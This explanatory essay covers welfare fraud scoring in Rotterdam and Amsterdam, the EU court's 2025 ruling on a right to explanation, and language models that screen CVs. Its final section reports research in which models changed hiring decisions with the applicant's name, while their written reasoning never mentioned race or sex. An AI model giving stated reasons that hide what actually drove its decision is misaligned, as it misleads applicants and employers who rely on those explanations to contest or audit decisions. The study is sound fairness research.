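The reporters counted a score as high risk if it was in the top tenth of scores in the training data, a cut-off they took from the city's own code. They ran two tests. The first compared groups, such as men and women, as they appeared in the records. For the second, they made two copies of all the records, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and scored both, so they could compare each person's score as a man with the same person's score as a woman.

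| Characteristic | Real groups | Altered records |
|---|---|---|
| Being a parent | Parents were overrepresented among high scores by a factor of almost 1.7 | Overrepresented by a factor of 1.09 (with one child) |
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher than men's | Average score almost 0.02 higher |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to have a high score | More than 1.5 times as likely |

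Most of the gap between parents and other recipients came from traits that are common among parents, such as having been in a relationship. But women differed from men in ways that lowered their scores, perhaps by speaking better Dutch, which hid part of the penalty for being a woman. With everything else equal, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to get a high score.

About 20 features concerned language. When the reporters changed these together, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to get a high score as people with good Dutch. Changing age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, and young people scored highest.

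The reporters also changed several characteristics at once to create what they called archetypes, based partly on recipients they had interviewed. A mother with money problems was almost three times as likely to get a high score as a man with the opposite characteristics. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to get one as a single Dutch man. If everyone in the training data had shared the migrant mother's characteristics, more than 26 percent would have had high scores, instead of 10 percent.

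Altering records in this way resembles a counterfactual explanation in reverse. The reporters started from a change rather than from the decision a person wanted, and measured its effect on thousands of people. This revealed a pattern that no single recipient could have seen. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test over attributions.

The reporters had the original model, so unlike ProPublica with COMPAS, they did not need a surrogate. The closest they came to one was a table of average scores for men and women with and without children. Women's average score was 0.018 higher than men's among people with children and 0.022 higher among people without. Those four averages would be a very crude surrogate for predicting a recipient's score, because they leave out some 300 other features.

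### What the tests could not settle

A higher score is not necessarily a mistake, because a model designed to find violations should give young recipients higher scores if they break the rules more often. To check whether they do, the reporters needed data on who had broken the rules, ideally for a random sample, but the city withheld it. They could therefore show that the model treated groups differently, but not how often it was wrong about each. Some of the altered profiles they tested also described people who were unlikely to exist, such as a person over 60 with a young child.

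Still, we have reasons to distrust what the model learned about age. Age was its most influential feature, and it scored people under 27 highest, but the training data included only 52 of them, compared with about 880 in a representative set of records. The city had also chosen many of the people in the data because of anonymous tips or themed investigations, which might cover, for example, all the young men on welfare in one neighborhood. A group that the city investigated more thoroughly could look more dishonest than it was.

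The model was also not very accurate. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the city's accuracy curve for the reporters, called it "essentially random guessing". About 21 percent of recipients in a random sample had broken a rule, and according to internal documents the model was 50 percent better than random selection. By that estimate, 1,000 investigations would have found about 315 violations with the model and 210 without it. An official with a fixed number of investigators might reasonably value the 105 extra cases, but about 685 of the 1,000 people investigated would have broken no rule.

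### Features that nobody could explain

Some of the model's features, such as changes in a person's living situation, were obviously connected with welfare rules. Others had no obvious connection, including whether a person played sports and how often they had e-mailed the city (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Frequent e-mails could come from someone trying to keep a complicated story consistent or from someone who conscientiously reports every change. The score depended on e-mail frequency in both cases, and reading the model's decision trees would not have revealed why.

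The model also used caseworkers' impressions, including comments on physical appearance. In the altered records for a migrant man, removing caseworkers' comments on attitude slightly raised the score. People with poor Dutch tended to have fewer such comments, so an empty field may have been a proxy for language ability. The database had codes for 265 languages, but many recipients had the code 0, which the city admitted it did not understand. People with this code were overrepresented among those with high scores. The zero heart rates in the pneumonia records were similarly puzzling, but researchers were able to explain them.

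A process explanation might have helped, because Rotterdam's auditors had found that nobody could trace which choices the city had made on ethical questions. Rotterdam told the national government that its developers looked critically at whether features were useful and non-discriminatory, according to an answer to parliamentary questions published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. The city also accepted that it should document these checks better.

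van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have spotted the biases before it used the model, by examining the categories in its data against the history of Dutch welfare. That is plausible for gender, parenthood and language, which have been in dispute for a long time. It is less so for sports and e-mails, where there is little history to consult.

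### What Rotterdam said in its defense

Rotterdam said it wanted to find changes in recipients' finances and living situation early, so that people would receive neither too much nor too little. This was a fairly reasonable aim, because recipients must report such changes, and the longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more they may have to pay back. In a document for the city council, the municipality added that a re-examination also looks at whether the recipient needs support. The model was one of three ways of selecting people for re-examination, alongside random samples and themed investigations.

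Rotterdam accepted the reporters' overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the features it selected four times before it stopped using the model in 2021, two years before the investigation appeared. It now considered the language features an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background, but pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also have trouble reading. The model's code included a script to check whether any gender, age group, district or relationship status was overrepresented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that it had never used the script.

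The auditors made six recommendations in 2021, and the city's executive accepted them all. Their follow-up report, *Kleur bekennen*, was milder. According to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*, the auditors identified more than 60 possibly risky algorithms, some of which were missing from the city's public register. Their main criticism was that civil servants, rather than elected politicians, were deciding which risks were acceptable. According to a leaflet from Gemeente Rotterdam, recipients may now be called in either at random or as part of an investigation into a particular subject. These selection methods are much easier to explain than the model was, although themed investigations had helped to skew the model's training data.

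### Amsterdam's model with fifteen features

Amsterdam tried to build a fraud model, Smart Check, that would avoid these problems. Smart Check scored new welfare applications rather than existing recipients. It was meant to replace the first screening, in which an employee decides whether an application needs investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants but reject more of those it investigated. It also wanted the model to be fairer and more accurate than its caseworkers. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the documents and code in January 2023, the city complied at once.

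Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes Smart Check as an explainable boosting machine, an additive model like the one for pneumonia. It used only 15 features and sent applications that scored above 0.56 to an investigator. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry on the model in the government's Algorithm Register, lists an applicant's address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits among the data. The features did not include gender, nationality or ethnic background.

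This removed much of the opacity that the reporters had found in Rotterdam. The city published a description before the pilot ended, and staff could see which facts had led to a flag. Most of the 15 features were clearly related to eligibility. For example, people with enough savings do not qualify for welfare. The entry also describes three human checks. One employee confirmed that a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision.

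Amsterdam also consulted widely, but its Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, opposed the pilot, partly because of the risk of discrimination. A 2025 MIT Technology Review article, republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that city council members first heard about the project in the month the pilot was due to start, after years of work. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing the council instead of asking it to vote.

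### Four ways to count wrongly flagged applicants

To test the first version, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Comparing the flags with the experts' judgments gave the city something that the reporters in Rotterdam never had, the number of mistakes for each group. Converted to figures per 1,000 applicants, the results that Lighthouse Reports gives for the original model are:

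| | Without Dutch citizenship | With Dutch citizenship |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 530 | 346 |
| Wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Applicants who did not need investigation | 403 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all flagged | 33% | 40% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigation | 44% | 26% |

The model flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and honest non-Dutch applicants were much more likely to be investigated than honest Dutch applicants. But flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, so someone who thinks flags should be equally reliable for both groups could call the model biased against Dutch people.

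The city chose to equalize the second row, the number of wrongly flagged people per 1,000 in each group, because it wanted to spread the harm of unwarranted investigations evenly. But if it had reduced the non-Dutch figure from 177 to 137, an honest non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34 percent chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26 percent for an honest Dutch applicant. The chances would differ because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants did not need investigation. The two groups can be equal on both measures only if that share is the same in each group or the model never flags anyone wrongly.

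The table also depends on the experts having judged correctly. The city admitted that "investigation-worthy", the label it had trained the model to predict, was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect foreigners, the model would have learned to flag foreigners more often, and its curves would still have looked sensible.

### Correcting the bias

The gap was larger for applicants with a non-Western nationality, who were almost twice as likely as Western applicants to be wrongly flagged. The city corrected this by giving some training records more weight than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and that 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western applicants were labeled investigation-worthy. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups contribute the equivalent of 50. The city then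 weights the other 60 Western applicants at 0.83 and the other 40 non-Western applicants at 1.25, so nationality and the label are no longer linked in the weighted data.

After the correction, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrongful flags. In internal tests, the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between parents and other applicants grew, as did the gap in how often a flag was wrong. The city did not check for bias against parents. De Zwart, a critic of the project, warned officials in a letter that a model can be fair to migrants as a whole and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postal codes.

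Nationality was not an input to the model, and the bias came through other features. It was visible only when someone sorted the mistakes by group, which required data that the model did not use. Reading the 15 curves would not have exposed it, and neither would Rotterdam's test of altering records. Switching an applicant's nationality would have left the score the same, so Amsterdam could truthfully have told every applicant that their nationality made no difference.

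Outsiders could not do that sorting alone, because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. The city instead ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself and returned the totals. The reporters had to trust these figures, though they saw no sign that anyone had altered them. But the city could not reproduce its division of the data into training and test cases, and some of its new results differed from those it had published.

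### The pilot and the decision to stop

In mid-2023 Amsterdam used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than the old process, although it was meant to flag fewer, and was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

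According to Lighthouse Reports, the extra flags probably arose because the cut-off score of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, but the city's usual screening flagged only about 7 percent of people. The cut-off would have been easy to raise. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may have contributed, since a pilot of this size leaves few wrongly flagged people in each group. The developers could read every curve in the model and still not know why the correction had worked on the old applications and failed on the new ones.

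In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. He later told the council it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot that had shown the algorithm to be heavily biased. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

Some people who had worked on Smart Check thought this was a mistake. De Koning, a member of the team, wanted about another year to test and improve it. Berkers, a data scientist who has since left the city, pointed out that stopping was also a choice, because the work went back to caseworkers. By the city's own analysis, their decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. Amsterdam has promised a report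 on that bias but has postponed it several times.

The strongest argument in the model's favor is that the tests designed for Smart Check also uncovered bias in the human process, which had no code or scores to inspect. This argument has little to do with the model's readability. But an error in a model affects every application, while a caseworker's habits affect only the applications that caseworker sees. Van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, was not surprised that the old process was biased, because her group had been saying so for years. The group would have preferred the city to address its own distrust of recipients and the rising cost of living. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

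### Welfare algorithms in 2026

In June 2026 Amnesty International called on governments to ban risk-profiling algorithms and to stop using them in the meantime (van Trigt, 2026). A ban would not remove discrimination from the rest of the process. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes an internal analysis at UWV, the Dutch benefits agency, according to which its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. Rotterdam and Amsterdam had used their models to choose whom to investigate, which happens before any fine is issued.

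France has a much larger system. The family benefits agency, CNAF, calculates more than 13 million suspicion scores a month from the data of over 32 million people. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, lists low income, unemployment and disability benefits among the factors that raise a score. The group is one of 25 organizations that have asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to ban the algorithm.

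CNAF had told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. In January 2026 CNAF presented a new algorithm that it called more transparent, along with the criteria it uses, an ethics committee and measures to reduce bias. Publishing the criteria reduces secrecy but does not answer the coalition's objection to the old model, which was that being poor or disabled should not make a person look more suspicious.

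The Dutch agency for income-related allowances already uses an algorithm closer to what de Zwart had in mind. The algorithm identifies parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, and the agency offers them a personal adviser. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted, most of them found through the algorithm. But according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), the agency has not entered the algorithm in the public register. In 2025 national auditors also found that staff who look for abuse of allowances could read advisers' notes on their conversations with parents.

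## A refused phone contract in Austria and the right to an explanation

Journalists obtained Rotterdam's model through freedom of information law, which covers public bodies. People turned down by a private company in the EU have to rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead. An Austrian woman did so after a mobile phone operator refused her a €10-a-month contract. Her case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled on February 27, 2025, that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them.

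### A high rating and a refusal

The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which sells such assessments. According to the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the customer, CK, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her anything more than it already had.

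D&B had given her little more than a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". The score suggested that her credit was very good, although the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that D&B had broken the law by telling CK too little, or at least by not justifying its silence. The decision became final, but it did not specify what D&B had to disclose. D&B disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had done enough. CK sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what she should receive. The expert listed four items:

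- the personal data that D&B had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that D&B had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted D&B to hand over comparable profiles of other people from about the same time, so that CK could check whether this information was true. According to Richard de la Tour (2024), the advocate general who advised the CJEU in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the expert wanted at least 25 profiles, with names.

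A simple example shows why the expert asked for so much. Suppose an agency gives each person up to 100 points each for age, address and time at that address, and averages the three. An applicant gets 80, 15 and 70 points, for a score of 55, and the agency's client requires 60. An applicant who knows only that the three factors have equal weight cannot tell that the address caused the refusal. With the four items on the expert's list, the applicant could repeat the calculation.

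### Whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Companies may make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Only recital 71 mentions an explanation, and recitals are introductory remarks that help courts interpret the regulation but do not create rights on their own. Article 15 separately lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

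Scholars disagreed about these passages. Goodman and Flaxman argued that the regulation would create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that it would not, because lawmakers had left the explanation out of Article 22, and because a company could satisfy Article 15 by describing in general terms how its system works. Selbst and Powles answered that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights. Edwards and Veale doubted that an explanation was the right remedy. Richard de la Tour cites all four papers and adopts Selbst and Powles's reading of "meaningful information".

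The CJEU took the same approach. It reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, and concluded that Article 15 gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. This settled the main dispute. A general description of the system, written before anyone applied, is no longer enough, because the explanation has to cover each person's result.

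The right still applies only to fully automated decisions, so a company could try to avoid it by having an employee sign each refusal. The CJEU had made this harder in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit bureau Schufa that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Without that ruling, D&B could have argued that it only supplied a number and the phone operator made the decision. The operator might have known nothing about the formula. A system like Amsterdam's Smart Check, which only chose applications for people to investigate, might still fall outside the right.

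### What a company must explain

The CJEU's central holding addresses secrecy by requiring a company to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to someone's data to reach a particular result. The GDPR also covers people who do not know that a scoring system exists. Article 15 entitles people to learn whether automated decision-making took place, and other articles require companies to tell them without being asked.

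The word "actually" mattered for CK because what D&B had told her did not match the refusal. The CJEU said that if D&B had produced a separate profile for the phone operator, CK could demand to see it, since data that a company generates about someone are also that person's data. D&B would also have to explain why that profile differed from the result it had sent her.

It is less clear how detailed the explanation must be. The English text of the judgment requires that the person be able to understand which of their data the company used. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release that does not bind the court, adds that they must understand how the company used the data. In the example, a company could meet the narrower requirement by naming age, address and time at the address, but the applicant would know no more about the cause of the refusal than before. The wider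 reading fits better with a duty to explain procedure and principles. Richard de la Tour had recommended that people learn the method, the criteria and their weights.

### Why a formula is not enough

The CJEU also held that a company does not meet its duty merely by sending someone a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. This holding addresses the expertise barrier.

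But the holding can also disadvantage the customer. The Vienna court's expert thought that CK needed the formula to understand and challenge her profile. She might not have been able to use it alone, but she could have shown it to a specialist. Richard de la Tour concluded that companies need not disclose their algorithms to customers, though they may choose to if they also explain them. He thought this would prevent most conflicts with trade secrets.

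He also wanted customers to receive enough information to verify that the stated method and criteria had produced the result. The Vienna court had asked the CJEU about exactly this, but the CJEU's answer does not include such a test. It said only that another part of Article 15 lets people check whether their personal data are correct. CK could therefore find a wrong address in her file, but she might have to trust D&B's account of how it had used a correct one.

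On inscrutability, the CJEU held that the complexity of a system does not relieve a company of the duty to explain it. American regulators took the same position on credit refusals in 2022, but added that a lender may not use a model that prevents it from giving specific reasons. The CJEU did not impose that restriction, and it did not say what a company should do if nobody can understand the model.

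### What different data would have changed

The CJEU said the Vienna court could find it sufficient for D&B to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This closely resembles a counterfactual explanation, which a company can produce even if its model is inscrutable.

The applicant in the example needs 15 more points for address to reach a score of 60. The agency could say that an address worth at least 30 points would have been enough, or that every three extra points for address raise the score by one, which is a rate of change like those in a linear surrogate. The CJEU's wording allows both explanations and does not specify which data the company should vary. Getting 85 points for time at the address instead of 70 would also have been just enough to pass, so an agency could mention only that factor, which seems harmless. The applicant would then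 not learn how badly the address itself had counted against them.

This suggestion also blurs the distinction between logic-based explanations, which describe the rules, and counterfactuals, which describe only what mattered in one case. Selbst and Barocas had read European law as requiring logic-based explanations, but the CJEU apparently accepts that a person can learn enough about the "logic involved" without learning the rules. However, the CJEU addressed only what one court could decide about one type of profiling, and it did not declare counterfactuals sufficient everywhere.

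### Who may see a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or personal data about other people, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see, but it cannot withhold everything.

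Under this holding, the company can no longer decide for itself what is secret. An authority can also check claims that a customer could not, for example by comparing CK's profile with those of the 25 other people without showing her their names. But the Vienna court noted that if only the authority sees the details, the customer may be unable to tell whether the company's explanation is accurate, and so may find it hard to contest the decision. The arrangement also requires the authority to have staff who can understand the model.

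### Does any holding reach nonintuitiveness?

The agency in the example could tell the applicant that they were refused because their address had a low value, and that they would have passed with an address worth 30 points. It could also show the authority the formula. That would meet every clear requirement of the ruling, but the applicant would still not know why their address is worth only 15 points. Perhaps many former customers in that district left bills unpaid, perhaps the agency had data on only a few of them, or perhaps the district is a proxy for ethnic origin.

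Some of the CJEU's language could support a broader duty. The court quotes official guidelines under which companies should tell people about "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on" in a decision. A rationale might include a reason for using addresses at all, but because of the "or", a company can name its criteria instead. The "procedure" that the company must explain is the one it applied to the customer's data, which does not obviously include how its developers chose the factors. Even Richard de la Tour's more demanding test, which requires a "causal link", is about whether the company's criteria led to its result, not whether living in a certain district is related to paying a phone bill.

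The ruling therefore does little about nonintuitiveness. The best argument for extending it is that the CJEU derives the right to an explanation from the right to contest a decision. A person who wants to correct a wrong address needs to know only that the address counted, but one who thinks it unfair to use addresses at all needs to know how the company could justify using them. A later court could decide that an explanation without this justification is not meaningful.

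### Gaming and trade secrets as defenses

D&B defended its silence by citing a trade secret. Other organizations warn that people would game a system if they knew how it worked. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg examine both defenses. They treat the public as a principal and the organization as an agent that is supposed to act in the public's interest but also has its own interests. Gaming and trade secrets can be real concerns, but an organization could also cite them to hide a careless or biased system.

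Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only under four conditions. The system must use imperfect stand-ins for what it is meant to measure. People must be able to change the disclosed facts, and doing so must take little effort or money. The change must also improve someone's result without making them more deserving of it.

They imagine a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it requires applicants to have volunteered ten hours a week for five years, it can publish the rule, because hardly anyone without that devotion would go to so much trouble. If it requires only ten hours of volunteering in total, many people could qualify just to get the job, but that rule would be a poor measure of devotion even if nobody gamed it. Occasionally a rule is both accurate and easy to game. Police might identify gang members by watching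 who enters a secret hideout, and the gang could defeat this by moving if it found out.

Judged by these conditions, a gaming defense would have been weak in CK's case, because nobody can change their date of birth and few people would move house to get a phone contract.

Trade secrets are meant to encourage innovation by preventing competitors from copying an invention before the inventor has recovered its cost. The protection is normally limited, because competitors may take a product apart to see how it works or invent the same thing independently. Cofone and Strandburg point out that these limits often fail for scoring systems. Each of the thousands of people scored sees only their own result, and the organization using the system may be the only one with the data needed to build a rival. It may have collected those data cheaply in the course of other business. Secrecy can then last much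 longer than the investment would justify. The case for secrecy is even weaker when a government has paid a company to develop the system, since the contract covers the cost.

Competition also rewards good products only if buyers can judge their quality. A phone operator cannot easily tell how many reliable applicants a credit agency has led it to refuse, because those applicants never become customers.

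### Error rates as a reason to demand more

Cofone and Strandburg propose that organizations first disclose information that neither helps people game a system nor lets competitors copy it. Their procedure has three stages:

1. An organization that makes important decisions with an algorithm publishes how the outcomes are distributed across social groups. It also publishes its estimated error rates for each group, separating people it wrongly refused from people it wrongly approved, and explains how it made the estimates.
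2. If the errors fall unevenly, the law presumes that something may be wrong with the design, and the organization has to justify the pattern.
3. If it cannot, an authority orders further disclosure, for instance of the training data, the features or parts of the code. Sensitive details might go only to auditors, a regulator or a court.

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. In one example, a system that is wrong about 10 percent of people overall is wrong about 3 percent of group A and 35 percent of group B, which can happen if group B makes up slightly more than a fifth of the population. Mistakes in people's favor do not make up for the others. If an agency's scores are less accurate for one group, some members will miss out on loans they could have repaid, while others will receive loans they cannot repay and damage their credit records, which may later become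 training data.

An organization's error patterns can also cast doubt on its stated reason for secrecy. If it already approves many people who do not qualify, it seems to tolerate such mistakes. Cofone and Strandburg would suspect another motive if it refused to disclose anything because a few more people might cheat their way to approval.

The proposal is hardest to apply to the people who have most reason to complain. The phone operator turned CK away, so nobody will ever know whether she, or anyone else it refused, would have paid. Cofone and Strandburg answer that an organization can estimate its error rates from test data or by reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly. If it can't produce any estimate, that is a warning sign, and the distribution of outcomes can still prompt questions. But a thorough review of CK's finances would only give a better prediction of whether she would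 pay.

Cofone and Strandburg also go too far when they write that equal error profiles make it reasonable to conclude that a system is unbiased. In Amsterdam, the experts' judgments of what counted as an error may have been biased, and different ways of counting mistakes in the same figures favored different groups. This objection doesn't defeat the proposal, because it uses error rates only to decide who must answer further questions, not to prove discrimination.

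Such a procedure would address nonintuitiveness better than the explanation that CK won. If reliable payers in some groups were refused unusually often, it could force an agency to defend its use of addresses, and that defense would be part of a process explanation. The procedure still would not reveal why people in one district leave more bills unpaid. CK could not have started it with her own file alone, because one mistaken refusal does not show a pattern.

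### After the ruling

The CJEU interprets EU law but does not decide the dispute itself, so CK's case went back to the court in Vienna for it to decide what D&B must tell her. Courts in other EU countries must follow the same interpretation when they face similar questions.

In Germany, Schufa announced in 2025 that it would introduce a simpler score based on 12 criteria. People can look up their points for each criterion and add them up themselves. This removes most of the secrecy, and nobody needs training to do the sum. One of the criteria is how long a person has lived at their current address, which also appeared on the American scorecard that Taylor studied in 1980. A complete table of points can show how much a recent move lowers someone's score, but not why moving should make them a worse risk.

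In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR as part of a package to reduce the cost of complying with the EU's digital rules (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The draft would clarify that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. It would also let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might use that provision against a customer who wants an explanation in order to sue, although contesting an automated decision is itself a right under the GDPR.

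EU member states agreed on their position on the Digital Omnibus on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own in February 2027. The Council and Parliament will then negotiate, so the articles that the CJEU interpreted remain in force for now.

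The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. Article 86 applies when an organization makes a decision that significantly harms someone and bases it on the output of a high-risk AI system. High-risk systems include most of those used for credit scoring and recruitment. The organization must explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the right CK relied on, this one also covers decisions in which an employee takes part. Because the duty falls on the organization that used the system, a customer in CK's position would probably ask the phone operator for an explanation, not D&B. The article's wording does not require the operator to explain why a factor predicts unpaid bills.

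Lawmakers adopted the AI Act in 2024 and set August 2, 2026, as the date Article 86 would start to apply. The Commission later proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, including the definition of such systems, but not Article 86. The Council approved the final amendments in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). If the definition takes effect after Article 86 does, a company can argue that the article does not yet cover any system.

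## A language model that screens job applicants and states its own reasons

The models in the earlier cases returned a score, which people then had to explain. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can reject a job applicant and write a paragraph explaining why. An employer with a duty to explain its decisions could forward that paragraph. Researchers have tested whether such paragraphs are true, for example by submitting the same CV under different names.

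### How a language model rates a CV

An employer or its software supplier gives the model an instruction in ordinary language, a job description and the applicant's CV. The instruction might tell the model to act as a screening agent and answer yes or no, with or without a few sentences of reasoning first. The model splits the text into words and parts of words and represents each piece as a long list of numbers, called activations. It recalculates these lists in many successive layers, so that each list comes to reflect the surrounding text. It uses the last layer to compute how likely each possible next word is, including "yes" and "no". It produces any reasoning the same way, one word at a time, adding each new word to the text it uses to calculate the next.

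Rotterdam's fraud model was also inscrutable, but somebody had chosen and named each of its features, which nobody does for a language model that screens CVs. An applicant's name, college or phrasing could each affect the answer, and auditors have no list of such features to check. The numbers the model computes internally, called activations, are also unlabelled. Researchers often find that a concept such as a person's sex corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of many activations, but they have to look for it.

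An employer also has less to describe in a process explanation. A lender can say that it trained its model to predict unpaid loans, but an employer that uses a general-purpose language model may not have trained it on any hiring records. The employer can publish the instruction it gave the model, but the model's developer made most of the choices that determine how the model responds.

### How common AI screening is

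In December 2025 SHRM, an American association for human resources (HR) professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them. Thirty-nine percent said their HR department used AI (60 percent in the largest organizations), and 27 percent reported using it in recruiting. CV screening is one of the common uses, according to SHRM (2026). Resume Genius (2026), a company with a commercial interest in CVs, surveyed 1,500 US hiring managers and hiring team members and found much higher figures. Eighty-seven percent used AI somewhere in recruitment, and 58 percent used it to screen CVs. Both surveys covered AI in general, so neither shows how many employers use language models.

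It is also unclear how often a person checks the result. Between March 2025 and January 2026, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, spoke to over 30 employers who volunteered. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making some decisions without meaningful human involvement, and that employers need to tell candidates more about the automation. Some applicants may therefore not know that software rejected them.

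### The same CV under two names

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models 111 real CVs of information technology workers. They submitted each CV several times, changing only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every instruction also contained one of four warnings against bias, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement about fairness. The researchers compared how often the models recommended an interview for each group.

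When the prompt contained little more than a CV and a short instruction, the gaps were close to zero, as earlier studies had found. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

These additions produced gaps despite the warnings. When the instruction described a job at Meta, the gap between Black and white candidates in one open model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 percentage points to 11. Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, but came back when the researchers also told them to be highly selective. All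 the gaps favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men, and the gaps by sex were generally smaller.

Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about people from all backgrounds in Meta's description caused the gaps. They deleted every phrase about diversity, and the gaps stayed about the same. They also found gaps in the same direction with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir. The experiment shows that names changed the decisions, but not why a paragraph about a company's culture would cause this.

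The tests were still simpler than real hiring. They covered one occupation, two racial groups and two sexes, and most did not include a detailed job description.

### What the written reasons left out

For the models that wrote out their reasoning, Karvonen and Marks searched the text for keywords and had GPT-4o read it. They found no mention of race or sex.

In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet, which its developer had trained to reason before answering, recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often than for white and male ones. Its decision on 63 CVs changed when the name and pronouns changed. Again, none of the reasoning mentioned race or sex.

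In one of these cases, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" on the same CV, which described about 20 years in information technology, mostly for the government and the military, and a degree in electrical engineering. In its reasoning for both, the model praised the experience and listed the military background and the CV's format as concerns. It concluded for Williams that "the core IT skills are transferable", but for Baker that the same background and an "outdated resume format" might keep him out of the top tier.

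The explanation for Baker's rejection could be misleading even if everything it said about his CV was true, because the same facts did not stop Williams from getting an interview. Someone who read only the rejection would find little to object to, since Baker's background was mostly military and a technology company might reasonably care about that. One such pair could be due to chance, since a language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. But chance would favor each group about equally often, and these decisions favored Black and female candidates.

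The warnings against bias may have contributed to the absence of race from the stated reasons. If a model has been instructed not to consider race, giving race as a reason would show that it had not followed the instruction. Real employers have good reason to include such warnings, so they would face the same problem.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on how models explain themselves, adds that asking for an explanation may influence the decision. In the Meta experiment, for example, the gap vanished when the models had to reason first. An employer that tested its screener with written reasoning and then turned the reasoning off to save money would be using a system it had not tested.

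### A search for unstated influences

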